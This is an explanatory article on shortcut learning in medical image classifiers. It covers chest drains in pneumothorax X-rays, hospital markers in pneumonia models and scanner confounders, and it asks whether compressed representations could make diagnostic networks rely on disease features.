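# Compressed representations in medical diagnosis: can they make models rely on the disease and not on shortcuts?

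## How a diagnostic model can be right for the wrong reason

A medical image classifier is a program that takes a scan and returns the probability that the patient has a given disease. Most are now neural networks, which developers train on large collections of past images with known diagnoses. A network can score well on test images and still fail in the clinic if it has learned to recognise something that merely accompanies the disease in the collected images. Researchers call this shortcut learning, and one remedy they have proposed is to limit how much information the network keeps about each image.

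The standard example is pneumothorax, in which air gets between the lung and the chest wall and the lung collapses partly or completely. Doctors often treat it with a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out and is easy to see on an X-ray. Many X-rays of these patients are taken after the drain has gone in. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) reports that 80% of the pneumothorax images in the test set of one public archive contained a drain. A network that had learned to find only drains would get most of those cases right.

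### What training rewards

A computer reads an X-ray as a grid of brightness values. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) describes how the network processes this grid in two stages. An encoder turns the image into a list of numbers, called the representation. A much simpler stage, the classification head, then turns that list into a probability. The head has no other access to the image, so it cannot use anything the encoder leaves out.

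Both stages contain adjustable weights. During training, the computer runs a batch of labelled images through the network, measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the labels, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would reduce the error. It repeats this many thousands of times. Ordinary training, called "empirical risk minimisation" in the literature, minimises the average error on the training data and includes no safeguard against shortcuts.

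The usual error for one image is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct label. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit. A small calculation with this formula shows why a drain is worth learning. Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, built training sets in which 75% of the images with a pneumothorax show a drain and 75% of the images without one do not. Suppose that half the patients are sick. A network that ignores the image can do no better than answer 50% every time, and its error is 1 bit per image. That is also the entropy of the diagnosis, meaning the uncertainty in it before anyone has looked at the picture. (If only one patient in ten were sick, the entropy would be 0.47 bits, because "healthy" would usually be a safe guess.)

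A network that detects only drains gives a 75% probability of a collapsed lung when it finds a drain and 25% when it finds none. Its error is 0.42 bits in three cases out of four and 2 bits in the fourth, for an average of 0.81 bits. That is 0.19 bits less than the 1 bit it would average by always answering 50%. This difference is the mutual information between drain and diagnosis, the amount by which knowing one reduces the uncertainty in the other. Mutual information is zero only when two variables are independent, so any feature that is statistically related to the diagnosis can lower the error, whether it shows the collapsed lung itself or only the tube used to treat it.

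Larger encoders do not change this. Kina and Petersen make this point about foundation models, which are large encoders already trained on broad collections of images. A hospital can use one unaltered and add a new head. If the drain is recoverable from the representation and correlates with the label, nothing prevents the head from using it.

If a network could read the real sign of disease perfectly, the drain would add no information. But the edge of a collapsed lung is often a faint line, while the drain is conspicuous. Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025), in *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, describe simplicity bias, the general tendency of neural networks to settle on easy features even when these have nothing to do with the task.

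### Why a good test score can mislead

Developers usually test a network on a random portion of the archive that they held back from training. A common score is the AUROC, the probability that the model ranks a random sick patient above a random healthy one; 50% is chance. In the archive just described, the drain detector, which does not examine the lungs, ranks 56% of such pairs correctly because the sick patient has a drain and the healthy one does not. In another 38% of pairs, both patients have a drain or neither does, and each tie counts as half, so the AUROC is 75%.

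In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) demonstrated the problem with a toy network that sorted pictures of stars and moons. The network could have sorted the training pictures equally well by the object's shape, the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) or the object's position. It learned to use position, so it did very well on new pictures with the old layout but no better than chance when the experimenters moved the objects. No test on the old layout could have shown which of the three rules it was using. More pictures of the same kind would not have helped either, and Geirhos and colleagues observe that even very large datasets usually contain many opportunities for shortcuts.

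A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is unreliable where people will use the model. The natural check is an external test, on data from a hospital or other source that supplied no training data. If the second hospital takes its X-rays before anyone inserts a drain, the drain detector ties on every pair of patients and its score falls from 75% to 50%, which exposes the shortcut. If the second hospital also takes its X-rays after treatment, the score may stay at 75%, because an external test exposes only shortcuts whose relationship to the label changes in the new data.

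After that, there may be no further warning. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) points out that images in clinical use arrive without a confirmed diagnosis, so a model's accuracy there is difficult or impossible to measure.

### Four links between a feature and a disease

Features can be associated with a disease in at least four ways, three of which involve direct causation between the two. The rule that a model should use only causal features is therefore too loose.

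Smoking is a cause of pneumothorax. It raises the risk up to twentyfold in patients with no apparent lung disease, according to *Spontaneous Pneumothorax* (Jain, Kandula and colleagues, 2025). *Pneumothorax* (Herak, Korpar and colleagues, 2026) cites rates of roughly 7 to 18 such cases per 100,000 men a year, and twenty times a rate of 10 per 100,000 is only 0.2% a year. Traces of smoking in an image or a record would therefore give a model some information, but little about the state of the lung today.

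The visible edge of the lung is a disease feature, meaning that the disease itself produces it in the body. On an X-ray it appears as a thin line with a dark band between it and the chest wall, and no lung markings in the band. Jain and colleagues call this the key sign. Even a disease feature can be missing or misleading. When a patient lies flat, the air usually collects away from the upper outer part of the lung, where the line is easiest to see. *Thoracic abnormal air collections in patients in the intensive care unit* (Sakai, Hiyama and colleagues, 2020) cites a series of 68 pneumothoraces in intensive care, of which only 13% were in that part of the lung. A fold of skin can also imitate the line.

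The drain results from a clinician's decision about how to treat the disease. Of the 60 inpatients whom Herak and colleagues studied at a Croatian hospital, 44 got a drain. The decision depends on the size of the air pocket and the symptoms, but also on guidelines, the available equipment and expertise, and the patient's wishes. Treatment choices also change over time. *Trends in incidence of pneumothorax in England* (Zhong, Goldacre and colleagues, 2024) suggests that the COVID-19 pandemic may have hastened a move towards less invasive treatment there. Any such move weakens the link between drain and disease but doesn't change the anatomy of a collapsed lung.

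The scanner can predict pneumothorax even though it neither causes the disease nor results from it. Intensive care patients are usually X-rayed with a portable machine, and Sakai and colleagues note that mechanical ventilation commonly causes pneumothorax in the same wards. Severe illness therefore raises the chance of the disease and also determines which machine is used. This makes it a confounder, a variable that influences both the label and the image. Among intensive care patients who were all X-rayed with the portable machine, the machine no longer predicts anything. The ward is quite easy to infer from the image. *Optimising Chest X-Rays for Image Analysis by Identifying and Removing Confounding Factors* (2022) explains that patients who cannot stand have the X-ray plate behind their backs, so the beam enters from the front and makes the heart look larger.

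By the ordinary definition, which Castro and colleagues give, one variable causes another if forcing the first to change, with all else held constant, alters the likelihood of the second. Pneumothorax therefore causes chest drains just as it causes the visible lung edge. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call the drain a "non-causal" feature because it is the treatment, but that label, though understandable, is wrong by this definition.

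In a pneumothorax, air in the chest separates the lung from the chest wall whether or not anyone has noticed. A drain appears only after a doctor has found the disease, so a program that detects drains finds patients who have already been diagnosed. Patients without a drain need the program most. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues describe untreated pneumothorax as life-threatening and treated pneumothorax as usually benign. For the same reason, Graf, Sitek and colleagues (2020), in *Pneumothorax and chest tube classification on chest x-rays*, tested their detector on cases that had been missed in practice.

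"Causally relevant" therefore has to mean more than "causally linked". A workable reading is that the disease produces the feature in the body, without the help of anyone's decision about care, so that the feature can be there before the diagnosis and in any hospital. Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, give a formal version of this distinction for patient groups. They divide the image *X* into features *X*<sub>Z</sub> that the condition directly causes and features *X*<sub>A</sub> that belong to the group, such as skin pigmentation in a picture of a mole. A dataset is unbiased, in their definition, if

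P(*Y* | *X*<sub>Z</sub>) = P(*Y* | *X*<sub>Z</sub>, *X*<sub>A</sub>),

that is, if the group features say nothing more about the label *Y* once the disease features are known. One can put the drain in the place of *X*<sub>A</sub> and ask the same question of an X-ray archive.

### Whether the disease or the image comes first

In most diagnostic imaging, the disease causes what appears in the image, as when melanoma gives a mole its appearance. Castro and colleagues call the task of working back from such an image to the disease anticausal. To determine the causal direction, they ask whether digitally editing the image before it was labelled could have changed the label. An edit could not change a label that comes from a biopsy, because the pathologist examines tissue. But if the label is a dermatologist's verdict of "benign" or "suspicious" on the photograph, an edit could change it, so the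 image is the cause and the label is the effect.

Pneumothorax datasets can differ in whether their labels were made from the X-ray alone. In one that Kina and Petersen use, an image counts as positive if it comes with an outline marking the pneumothorax. Someone drew that outline on the X-ray, so editing the X-ray before it was outlined could have changed the label. Labels that developers extract from written radiology reports are harder to classify, because the radiologist may also have known the patient's blood results or history.

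This complicates the goal of making a model keep "the causes of the label". If the label is the disease itself, nothing in the image causes it, and the model has to look for effects. But when the label records a reader's judgement, everything that swayed the reader is a cause, and that may well include the drain. A radiologist who sees a tube has good reason to suspect a pneumothorax and may report one that the lung edge alone would not have revealed. A model that faithfully reproduces this radiologist's labels will have learned to use drains too.

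### Two senses of bias

The word "bias" has two meanings in this literature. Castro and colleagues use it as statisticians do, for a spurious correlation, such as the one between portable machines and pneumothorax. A model that relies on a spurious correlation makes systematic errors once that correlation changes. In work on fairness, "bias" usually refers to unequal accuracy between groups of patients, for instance men and women.

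A model can rely on a shortcut without performing unequally across groups, and it can perform unequally without a shortcut. A drain detector could fail men and women equally, and a model with no shortcut could do worse for a group that had few images in the training data. But a shortcut can also cause unequal performance. In *Slicing Through Bias*, Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024) examined a sample of labelled X-rays from CheXpert, a large public collection. About half of the pneumothorax patients of either sex had drains, but among patients without a pneumothorax, 23.0% of the men and 14.7% of the women had one. On these figures, a program that looked only for drains would reach an AUROC of about 68% for women and 64% for men, even though it doesn't use sex. Olesen and colleagues attribute much of the gap they found between the sexes in a real model to this difference in drains. Such a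 model could still rely on drains after information about sex was removed.

### What compression means here

Engineers also use "compression" to mean making a network smaller. Boland and colleagues mention one such method, knowledge distillation, in which a small "student" network learns to imitate the outputs of a large "teacher". The student needs less memory, but it can rely on shortcuts such as chest drains as much as the teacher did.

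Compressing a representation limits how much information the list of numbers between encoder and head carries about the image. Even a very large network can have a very compressed representation. The limit has to apply to the mutual information between image and representation, not just to the length of the list, since a single number with many decimal places can encode a great deal. The best-known way to set this limit is the information bottleneck, a training objective that keeps information about the label and penalises all other information about the input.

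The proposal is to train diagnostic models with a limit on how much information their representations can hold, so that there is room only for what the diagnosis requires. Its advocates expect the representations to keep the signs of the disease and discard information about drains, scanners and hospital markings.

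## Studies of models trained on hospital images

Most of the evidence that diagnostic models use shortcuts comes from retrospective studies, in which researchers reuse images that hospitals took during ordinary care. They train a model on those images, or use an existing one, and look for patients on whom it performs worse. The best-known studies date from 2018 to 2020 and mostly concern shortcuts that a person can see once someone points them out. Newer work, from 2025 and 2026, concerns shortcuts that are hard or impossible to see.

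### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, gathered 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the images had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% in Indiana.

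A network trained to detect pneumonia on images from both NIH and Mount Sinai reached an AUROC of 93.1% on new patients from those two places and 81.5% on patients from Indiana. Its separate scores at the two training hospitals, 80.5% at Mount Sinai and 73.3% at NIH, are more revealing than this drop. The combined score is higher because it also includes comparisons between patients from different hospitals. Recognising the hospital is nearly enough to rank those pairs correctly, since 91% of the pneumonia images came from Mount Sinai and 80% of the other images came from NIH. Zech and colleagues found that ranking patients by hospital alone, without the X-ray, would score 86.1%.

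A second network, trained only to identify which hospital an X-ray came from, was right for more than 99.9% of the images from NIH and Mount Sinai. One of its cues was a metal token that technicians put in the corner of the image to mark the patient's left or right side.

Zech and colleagues then built five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. The overall pneumonia rate was 5% in every set, and only the split of pneumonia patients between the hospitals changed.

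| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUROC at the two training hospitals | AUROC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 89.9% | 64.1% |
| 9% | 1% | 86.0% | 65.0% |
| 5% | 5% | 73.9% | 73.2% |
| 1% | 9% | 80.7% | 70.3% |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 84.9% | 68.3% |

When pneumonia was equally common at the hospitals the network was trained on, knowing the hospital did not help to predict the diagnosis, and the network did about as well in Indiana as at those hospitals. When nearly all the pneumonia patients came from Mount Sinai, a program given only the hospital would have scored about 76%. The network's internal score rose by 16 points, and its Indiana score fell. The token and the other marks of origin were presumably just as easy to read in all five training sets, but they helped to predict pneumonia only in the four where the rates differed.

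The Indiana figures are rough, because that archive contained only 39 pneumonia images and each score could be off by about nine points either way. The evidence that the shortcut inflated the internal scores is much stronger than the evidence that it lowered the external ones. In the original, unadjusted data, the network trained on both hospitals did better in Indiana (81.5%) than networks trained on Mount Sinai alone (75.6%) or NIH alone (72.5%). A wide gap between internal and external scores may therefore arise because the shortcut raised the internal score, even if the model is no worse at recognizing pneumonia in the lungs.

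Using images from only one hospital would not have removed the shortcuts. Among portable X-rays from Mount Sinai, a network could distinguish inpatient images from emergency department images without error, and pneumonia was more common among the inpatient images (41.1% against 32.8%). Zech and colleagues discovered how the network could do this only when they looked through the images by hand. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the archive stored the emergency images with black and white reversed.

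### COVID-19 images from separate sources

Early in the pandemic, developers had few X-rays of COVID-19 patients, so many took their positive images from a public collection of figures from scientific publications and websites, and their negative images from an older archive. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such a dataset from 408 positive images and the 112,120 images in the NIH archive. The NIH images date from 1992 to 2015, so none of those patients could have had COVID-19. But every positive image came from one source and every negative image from the other, so any consistent difference between the sources predicted the diagnosis perfectly.

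According to Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, DeGrave and colleagues designed a model representative of those in dozens of studies instead of testing the published models themselves. They made hundreds of variants of it because chance events during training can produce quite different models from the same method.

The networks did very well on held-out images from the same two sources, but they lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from the region of Valencia in Spain. The researchers also trained networks on the Spanish images, which seemed less likely to contain shortcuts because the positives and negatives came from the same region and the same research team had published both. These networks also did well on images from their own dataset and poorly on the other. All the Spanish negatives came from one hospital,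 while the positives came from several and from a different period, and these differences may have been enough for the networks to tell them apart.

DeGrave and colleagues checked some causes other than shortcuts that could explain the fall in score. Simpler networks showed the same gap, so excess complexity was not the cause. The task itself might also have changed. Authors probably publish X-rays with clear signs of COVID-19, whereas the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, and a patient can test positive with normal-looking lungs. But the gap persisted when the researchers counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of the disease.

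To find out what the networks were using, DeGrave and colleagues computed saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most influence a prediction. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also frequently highlighted the letters or tokens that mark left and right, which differed in style between the two sources, and arrows that appeared only in the published figures. They also highlighted the image borders, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart, where the sources differed in how patients stood and which side the beam came from. Swapping the side markers between a positive and a negative image shifted the predictions in the expected directions.

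The researchers also trained a pair of networks to redraw negative X-rays to resemble positive ones, and the reverse. These networks changed the opacity of the lungs, which is a genuine sign of disease, but they also added and removed side markers and altered the borders. The classifiers usually assigned the redrawn images to the new class. They probably used a mixture of disease features and shortcuts, but the proportions are hard to establish from such pictures.

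### Finding a shortcut inside one archive

Detecting a shortcut does not always require images from a second hospital. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues examined a copy of CheXNet, a widely studied network trained on the NIH archive. A radiologist looked through its mistakes and noticed that many of the pneumothoraces it had missed were in patients without a chest drain. The radiologist then recorded whether a drain was present in each pneumothorax image in the test set. The network's AUROC was 87% overall, 94% for the cases with drains and 77% for those without.

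The researchers also tried to find the problem automatically by grouping the pneumothorax images according to their representations. A drain appeared in 17% of the images in the group with many errors and 84% of those in the group with few. The same procedure did not separate the known subgroups in an archive of bone X-rays, so it can't replace the radiologist.

The difference between 94% and 77% could have arisen even if the network did not respond to drains, because doctors are more likely to drain a large pneumothorax, and a large one may be easier to see. Later evidence from Olesen and colleagues makes this explanation less convincing. In both the NIH archive and CheXpert, their networks gave higher probabilities of pneumothorax when a drain was present. In CheXpert, they also knew which patients without a pneumothorax had drains, and the networks gave these patients higher probabilities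 than those without drains. The size of the pneumothorax cannot explain this second difference, because neither group had one.

The most complete failure concerned hip fractures. In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) used 23,557 hip X-rays from Mount Sinai, about 3% of which had a fracture label. Their model reached an AUROC of 78%. They then tested it on smaller groups that paired each image showing a fracture with one from a similar patient without a fracture. When they matched patients for age and sex, the AUROC was still 76%. It dropped to 67% when they also matched for body mass index, pain and a recent fall. When they added circumstances of care, such as the scanner and whether the doctor had marked the order as urgent, it fell to 52%, which is indistinguishable from chance.

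The matching also removed some legitimate information. Old age raises the risk of a fracture, so a model that uses it is not making the same mistake as one that relies on the scanner. However, a model that detected the break itself should have kept most of its score after matching. Badgeley and colleagues applied the same procedure to a model that another team had trained in Adelaide, Australia, and its AUROC stayed at 99%. That team had about twice as many training images and a fracture rate of 12%. They also cropped each X-ray to the hip joint and kept it at high resolution, whereas the Mount Sinai model used whole images shrunk to 299 by 299 pixels. The Australian records contained fewer variables to match on, which made the test somewhat easier to pass.

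For the Mount Sinai model, Badgeley and colleagues took 2,048 features from a network trained on everyday photographs and reduced them to ten principal components, the ten combinations along which the X-rays varied most. A simple classifier then predicted fractures from those ten numbers. The model of scanner was the best single predictor of eight of them. The compressed representation mostly held information about the machine, with no detectable trace of the fracture. This result shows that making a representation small is not enough to make it favour the disease, but it is not direct evidence against the information bottleneck, which takes the diagnosis into account, unlike principal components.

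*Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019), by Julia Winkler and colleagues at the University of Heidelberg, tested a melanoma detector already approved as a medical device in Europe. The detector analyses dermoscopic images, which are magnified photographs of the skin. Some of the test images showed marks in gentian violet, a purple surgical ink. According to Healio's *Avoid skin markings in dermoscopic images* (2019), the ink raised the melanoma scores of harmless moles and significantly increased the number of false alarms. A plausible reason is that doctors mark the lesions they intend to remove, so ink and melanoma would often have appeared together in the training images. A patient with an inked mole may therefore get an unnecessary operation, whereas the error with chest drains may falsely reassure a patient who has no drain.

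### Several shortcuts with the same information

Developers who discover a shortcut can try to erase it from the images. This often fails because several features can each carry the same unreliable information, so a network that loses one can use another.

For example, covering the metal tokens in the pneumonia study would probably have made little difference. When Zech and colleagues divided the X-rays into 49 regions, an average of about 36 were each enough for the network to identify an NIH image with at least 95% certainty. The network also used pixels around each region, so these were not 36 separate clues. Similarly, blacking out every side marker in the COVID-19 images would still have left the borders and the patients' positions.

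Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026) tested redundancy more strictly in *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*. In photoacoustic imaging, a laser sends pulses of light into the body and a detector records the sound waves that tissue gives off as it absorbs the light. They compared four machines of the same make and model. Each left its own traces in the images because of factors such as broken sensors, electrical noise and differences in laser energy.

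Bender and colleagues then studied calf images from 295 people, about half of whom had peripheral artery disease, in which narrowed arteries reduce blood supply to the legs. Two of the four machines had produced these images. The researchers corrected the known defects in five steps, which removed much of the visible difference between the machines. On a scale where 0 means no statistical dependence, the link between image and machine fell from 0.440 to 0.189. The link between image and disease, the one doctors would care about, was only 0.043.

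A network could still identify the machine perfectly (AUROC 100%). The researchers trained new networks on smaller and smaller pieces of the images. Those given squares 3 millimetres across, about 1% of the original area, reached an AUROC of 98% when the images combined several wavelengths of laser light, and 74% with a single wavelength. These networks received nothing outside the square, so the traces of the machine must have been spread through the image.

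A model's ability to recognise the machine does harm only if the machine also predicts the diagnosis. In the original data it hardly did, because both machines had imaged similar numbers of sick and healthy people. Bender and colleagues therefore selected patients to create a correlation between machine and diagnosis, and chose its strength. At a strength of 0.5, with groups of equal size, 75% of the sick people would have been imaged on one machine and 75% of the healthy people on the other. The link between drain and diagnosis in the earlier example from Kina and Petersen is equally strong.

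Networks trained on data in which the diagnosis correlated with the imaging machine did well on test patients with the same correlation, but steadily worse as the researchers weakened and then reversed it. The share of healthy people they correctly cleared differed by 50 percentage points between the machines. Networks trained without the correlation had stable scores across the test sets and performed about equally on both machines. The bias was already apparent at a correlation of 0.25, which could easily arise by chance when recruiting patients for a small study. Bender and colleagues attribute this sensitivity partly to the diagnosis being difficult, with an AUROC of only about 77%, while identifying the machine was trivial. They also caution that the machines were different versions of the same model, which may have made them easier to tell apart.

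The patient's body can also supply redundant cues. Knopp and colleagues had already studied sex as a shortcut in photoacoustic diagnosis of the same disease in *Shortcut learning leads to sex bias in deep learning models* (2025). Networks can also recognise sex from brain scans and race from several kinds of medical image, although clinicians generally cannot.

Inspecting saliency maps one by one is of limited use for shortcuts of this sort, because a highlighted area may not look like anything recognisable. In *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) proposed comparing three networks instead: the diagnostic network being tested, one trained on balanced data to make the same diagnosis, and one that predicts the patient's sex. For each network, they rank the regions of the image by their influence on the output.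 If the tested network's ranking is more like the sex predictor's than the balanced network's, it is probably using sex. In tests on chest X-rays and brain scans, this resemblance increased with the strength of the link between sex and diagnosis in the training data, and the method could distinguish a shortcut in one place from one spread over the image. Developers can mask a shortcut confined to a corner of the image, but masking one spread through the lungs or brain would also remove signs of disease.

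In the COVID-19 data, an image's source completely determined its label. Some training methods are designed to remove information about the source from a network. DeGrave and colleagues point out that these methods cannot work when all positives come from one source, because a network that loses all information about the source also loses all information about the label.

### Shortcuts that pass an external test

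DeGrave and colleagues found evidence that some shortcuts may still work at a new hospital. Networks they trained to recognise a patient's sex or the direction of the X-ray beam worked well on both the American and the Spanish images. COVID-positive and COVID-negative patients were also positioned differently, in a similar way in both datasets. A COVID-19 detector could therefore use any of these cues and keep part of its score in the external test. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of their detectors' performance came from signs of the disease, because half of it disappeared in the external test and shortcuts may explain some of the rest. Their experiments support the first of these reasons better than the second. They showed that the cues were available in both datasets and that the detectors responded to positioning, but they did not measure how much of the remaining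 score the cues explained.

*Clinically focused multi-cohort benchmarking as a tool for external validation* gives more direct evidence about chest drains. It reports a test of CheXNet on X-rays of patients lying down, taken from outside the model's training data. The network did poorly on pneumothoraces without a drain and notably better on those with one, and its score rose as the researchers included more patients with drains. The same model could therefore pass or fail an external test at the same site depending on which patients the testers chose.

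A shortcut that arises from standard medical practice may be present in almost every hospital. Zech and colleagues mention chest drains and portable scanners, and warn that models that rely on them might generalise well and still be of little use.

Matching or dividing the test patients, as in the hip fracture study, can catch a shortcut that is the same in every hospital, but only if somebody has recorded it. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) criticises the standard practice of comparing scores across recorded categories, because it misses failures caused by properties of the image signal that no clinical record contains. Boland and colleagues consider it impractical to list every possible shortcut, because hospitals label their data inconsistently and the sources of shortcuts interact. They cite heart monitor cables, which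 models can use to predict atelectasis, a partial collapse of lung tissue. Few hospitals are likely to keep a searchable record of those cables.

### Cause and frequency

When a model's score falls at a new hospital, it is usually impossible to tell which difference between the hospitals caused the fall. Most of the Mount Sinai X-rays in the pneumonia study came from inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, while all the Indiana patients were outpatients. The labelling also differed, because a Mount Sinai image counted as positive if the radiologist had mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, which was a looser standard than at NIH. Any difference in illness, equipment or labelling could have altered the score. The tests with five artificial training sets show that unequal pneumonia rates encourage a network to use the hospital as a cue, but they do not show whether the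 network recognised the hospital by the token, the processing of the image or something else.

Scores can also fall without any change of hospital, so a lower score at a new hospital does not prove that a model relied on a shortcut. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) tested a COVID-19 model on two sets of patients from one institution. Its AUROC was 76% on the first set and 67% on the second, which covered a longer period of the pandemic. They retrained the model in several ways and redrew its training set 200 times, because the way patients happen to be divided can also affect a score.

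Poor results for one group of patients are ambiguous for the same reason. According to Oakden-Rayner and colleagues, the Adelaide hip fracture model detected 98.1% of all fractures but only 90.0% of the subtle ones, and faint fractures are harder to find even without a shortcut. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends the point to newer models that handle both images and text, whose average accuracy hid failures on particular findings. Its main result had to be repeated on an archive in which a radiologist had outlined each pneumothorax, because the labels in the NIH archive include patients already treated.

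Nobody knows how often diagnostic models fail because they rely on shortcuts. Researchers chose these cases because they suspected a problem, and most of the models were built for research, so the cases are not a random sample of the models hospitals use. Even in the pneumonia study, external scores were clearly lower than internal scores in only three of the five comparisons, although the small number of pneumonia cases in Indiana may have hidden other drops.

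Some models seem to work without the suspected shortcut, the drain. *Deep Learning-based Diagnosis and Localization of Pneumothorax on Portable Supine Chest X-ray* describes two systems whose developers excluded every image with a drain and marked the location of each pneumothorax for training. Both systems had an AUROC above 94%, so disease features alone can be enough for a good score, at least with such detailed labels.

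Some results don't show clearly whether a model relies on a shortcut. *Diagnostic performance with sensitivity/specificity optimized computer-aided detection to detect common abnormalities*, a 2026 evaluation of chest X-ray software, compared images with and without medical devices such as tubes. In one part of the study, unaided doctors found 78.4% of lung opacities when devices were present and 90.2% when they were absent. The software alone found 100.0% with devices and 96.7% without. It may have learned to associate devices with illness, or the patients with devices may have had larger opacities that the software could detect behind the tubes.

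## Controlled tests of what models and clinicians rely on

Hospitals differ in many ways at once, so researchers can rarely tell from a retrospective study which difference misled a model. In a controlled test, they change one thing, such as whether the lungs are visible, and compare the results.

### Hiding the diseased part of the image

If a network can still diagnose a lung disease with the lungs blacked out, it must be using something else. *Mask of Truth* (Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 93,203 chest X-rays from PadChest, a public archive. The researchers trained a separate network on each of five versions of the images: the full image, the image without the lungs, the image without a rectangular box containing the lungs, only the lungs, and only the box. They included the box because a lung-shaped hole still reveals the shape of the lungs.

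For pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, all five networks had AUROCs of 85% to 93% on new images prepared the same way as their training images. With the whole box removed, the lowest score for any of the five diseases was 74%, for pneumonia. A simple formula based only on the patient's birth year and sex and the direction of the X-ray beam scored 72% for effusion and 60% for pneumonia, so the rest of the image must have contained more useful information than those three facts.

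Some of that information could be legitimate. For example, fluid may extend beyond the outline of the lungs, and the heart remains visible when only the lungs are missing. Sourget and colleagues therefore asked a radiology resident to read a sample of the images. The resident found two of the 35 cases of disease in the images without lungs. One of the two was an enlarged heart in an image that still showed the heart.

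The images given to these networks had no lungs, so the scores show only that other cues were available. To test whether an ordinary network uses such cues, the researchers gave masked images to the network they had trained on full images. For all five diseases, it did better on images without lungs than on images with only lungs. On the lungs alone, its scores for effusion, pneumonia and atelectasis were close to chance.

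The ordinary network may have failed on the cut-out lungs partly because nothing in its training data looked like a pair of lungs on a black background. The network trained on such cut-outs scored at least 85% for effusion, so they do contain signs of the disease. The ordinary network probably used a mixture of cues, as the COVID-19 detectors did. When the researchers covered parts of an image to measure their influence, they found that both a pacemaker and the heart itself contributed to a diagnosis of an enlarged heart.

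An external test was inconclusive. On full images from the NIH archive, the networks trained without the box scored between 52% and 58%, which suggests that most of what they had learned was specific to PadChest. But the networks trained on lung cut-outs scored only slightly higher, at 53% to 60%, and neither group had been given full images before.

The same experiment gave a more reassuring result for glaucoma, at least at first. Doctors diagnose this eye disease partly from photographs of the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. On a collection of 1,345 photographs, networks trained and tested without the disc scored 58% or 44%, depending on the shape of the mask. Networks given only the disc, cut out along its edge, scored 78%, compared with 68% for those given the full photograph.

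Sourget and colleagues then enlarged the visible area around the disc in the glaucoma photographs but not in the healthy ones. Even the smallest enlargement raised the score of the network trained on discs to 100%. The network apparently treated a large disc as a sign of glaucoma. Doctors instead look at the size of the cup, the disc's central hollow, relative to the disc, because disc size alone does not indicate disease. Masking can show which part of an image a network depends on, but the network may still be using a feature of that part that does not indicate disease.

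### Beer, beans and knee X-rays

Researchers can also expose shortcuts by setting a task that has no medical answer. Brandon Hill, Frances Koback and Peter Schilling trained networks to predict from a knee X-ray whether the patient avoided beer or refried beans. According to Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability*, the AUROC was 73% for beer and 63% for beans. By comparison, the network that Bender and colleagues trained to detect peripheral artery disease scored only about 77%.

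Diet leaves no recognisable mark on the knee, but other facts about the patient do show in an X-ray. ZME Science reports that networks trained on the same collection of more than 25,000 X-rays identified the patient's sex with 98.7% accuracy, the clinical site with 98.2% and race with 92.1%. If more men than women in the collection drank beer, a network could predict beer drinking better than chance just by recognising sex. *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis* (Koback, Hill and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper on this collection, reports large differences between the sites in patients' characteristics and outcomes, so recognising the site could also help a network predict diet, as it did with pneumonia.

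A single cue is unlikely to explain the whole result. A yes-or-no cue would have to be 46 percentage points more common in one group than in the other to give an AUROC of 73% by itself. Several weaker cues together could produce the same score.

The researchers tried to remove confounders, including differences between clinical sites and X-ray machine manufacturers, and they standardised the images. *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer*, published by Dartmouth Health, the researchers' own institution, describes these attempts as "only marginally successful". When the researchers took away one cue, the networks learned to use another they had previously ignored. Bender and colleagues found the same redundancy among photoacoustic machines, but the cues in the knee X-rays included facts about the patients as well as traces of the equipment.

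The beer and bean scores show that networks will use irrelevant cues when a task has no better ones. Diagnostic tasks usually have better cues, so the experiment doesn't measure how much a network would use the irrelevant ones to detect arthritis. The researchers similarly warn that a network's ability to learn to recognise sex, site and year in the tests "merely establishes potential", and that the network may not use these variables when it is trained for another task.

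### Contrast and sharpness

Even in an X-ray with no tubes or printed letters, contrast and sharpness depend on the machine, its settings and the manufacturer's software. Developers cannot crop these properties out, because the signs of disease are themselves patterns of light and dark. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (Zhang, Griner and colleagues, 2023) presents a way to test a dataset for shortcuts based on these properties before anyone trains a diagnostic model on it.

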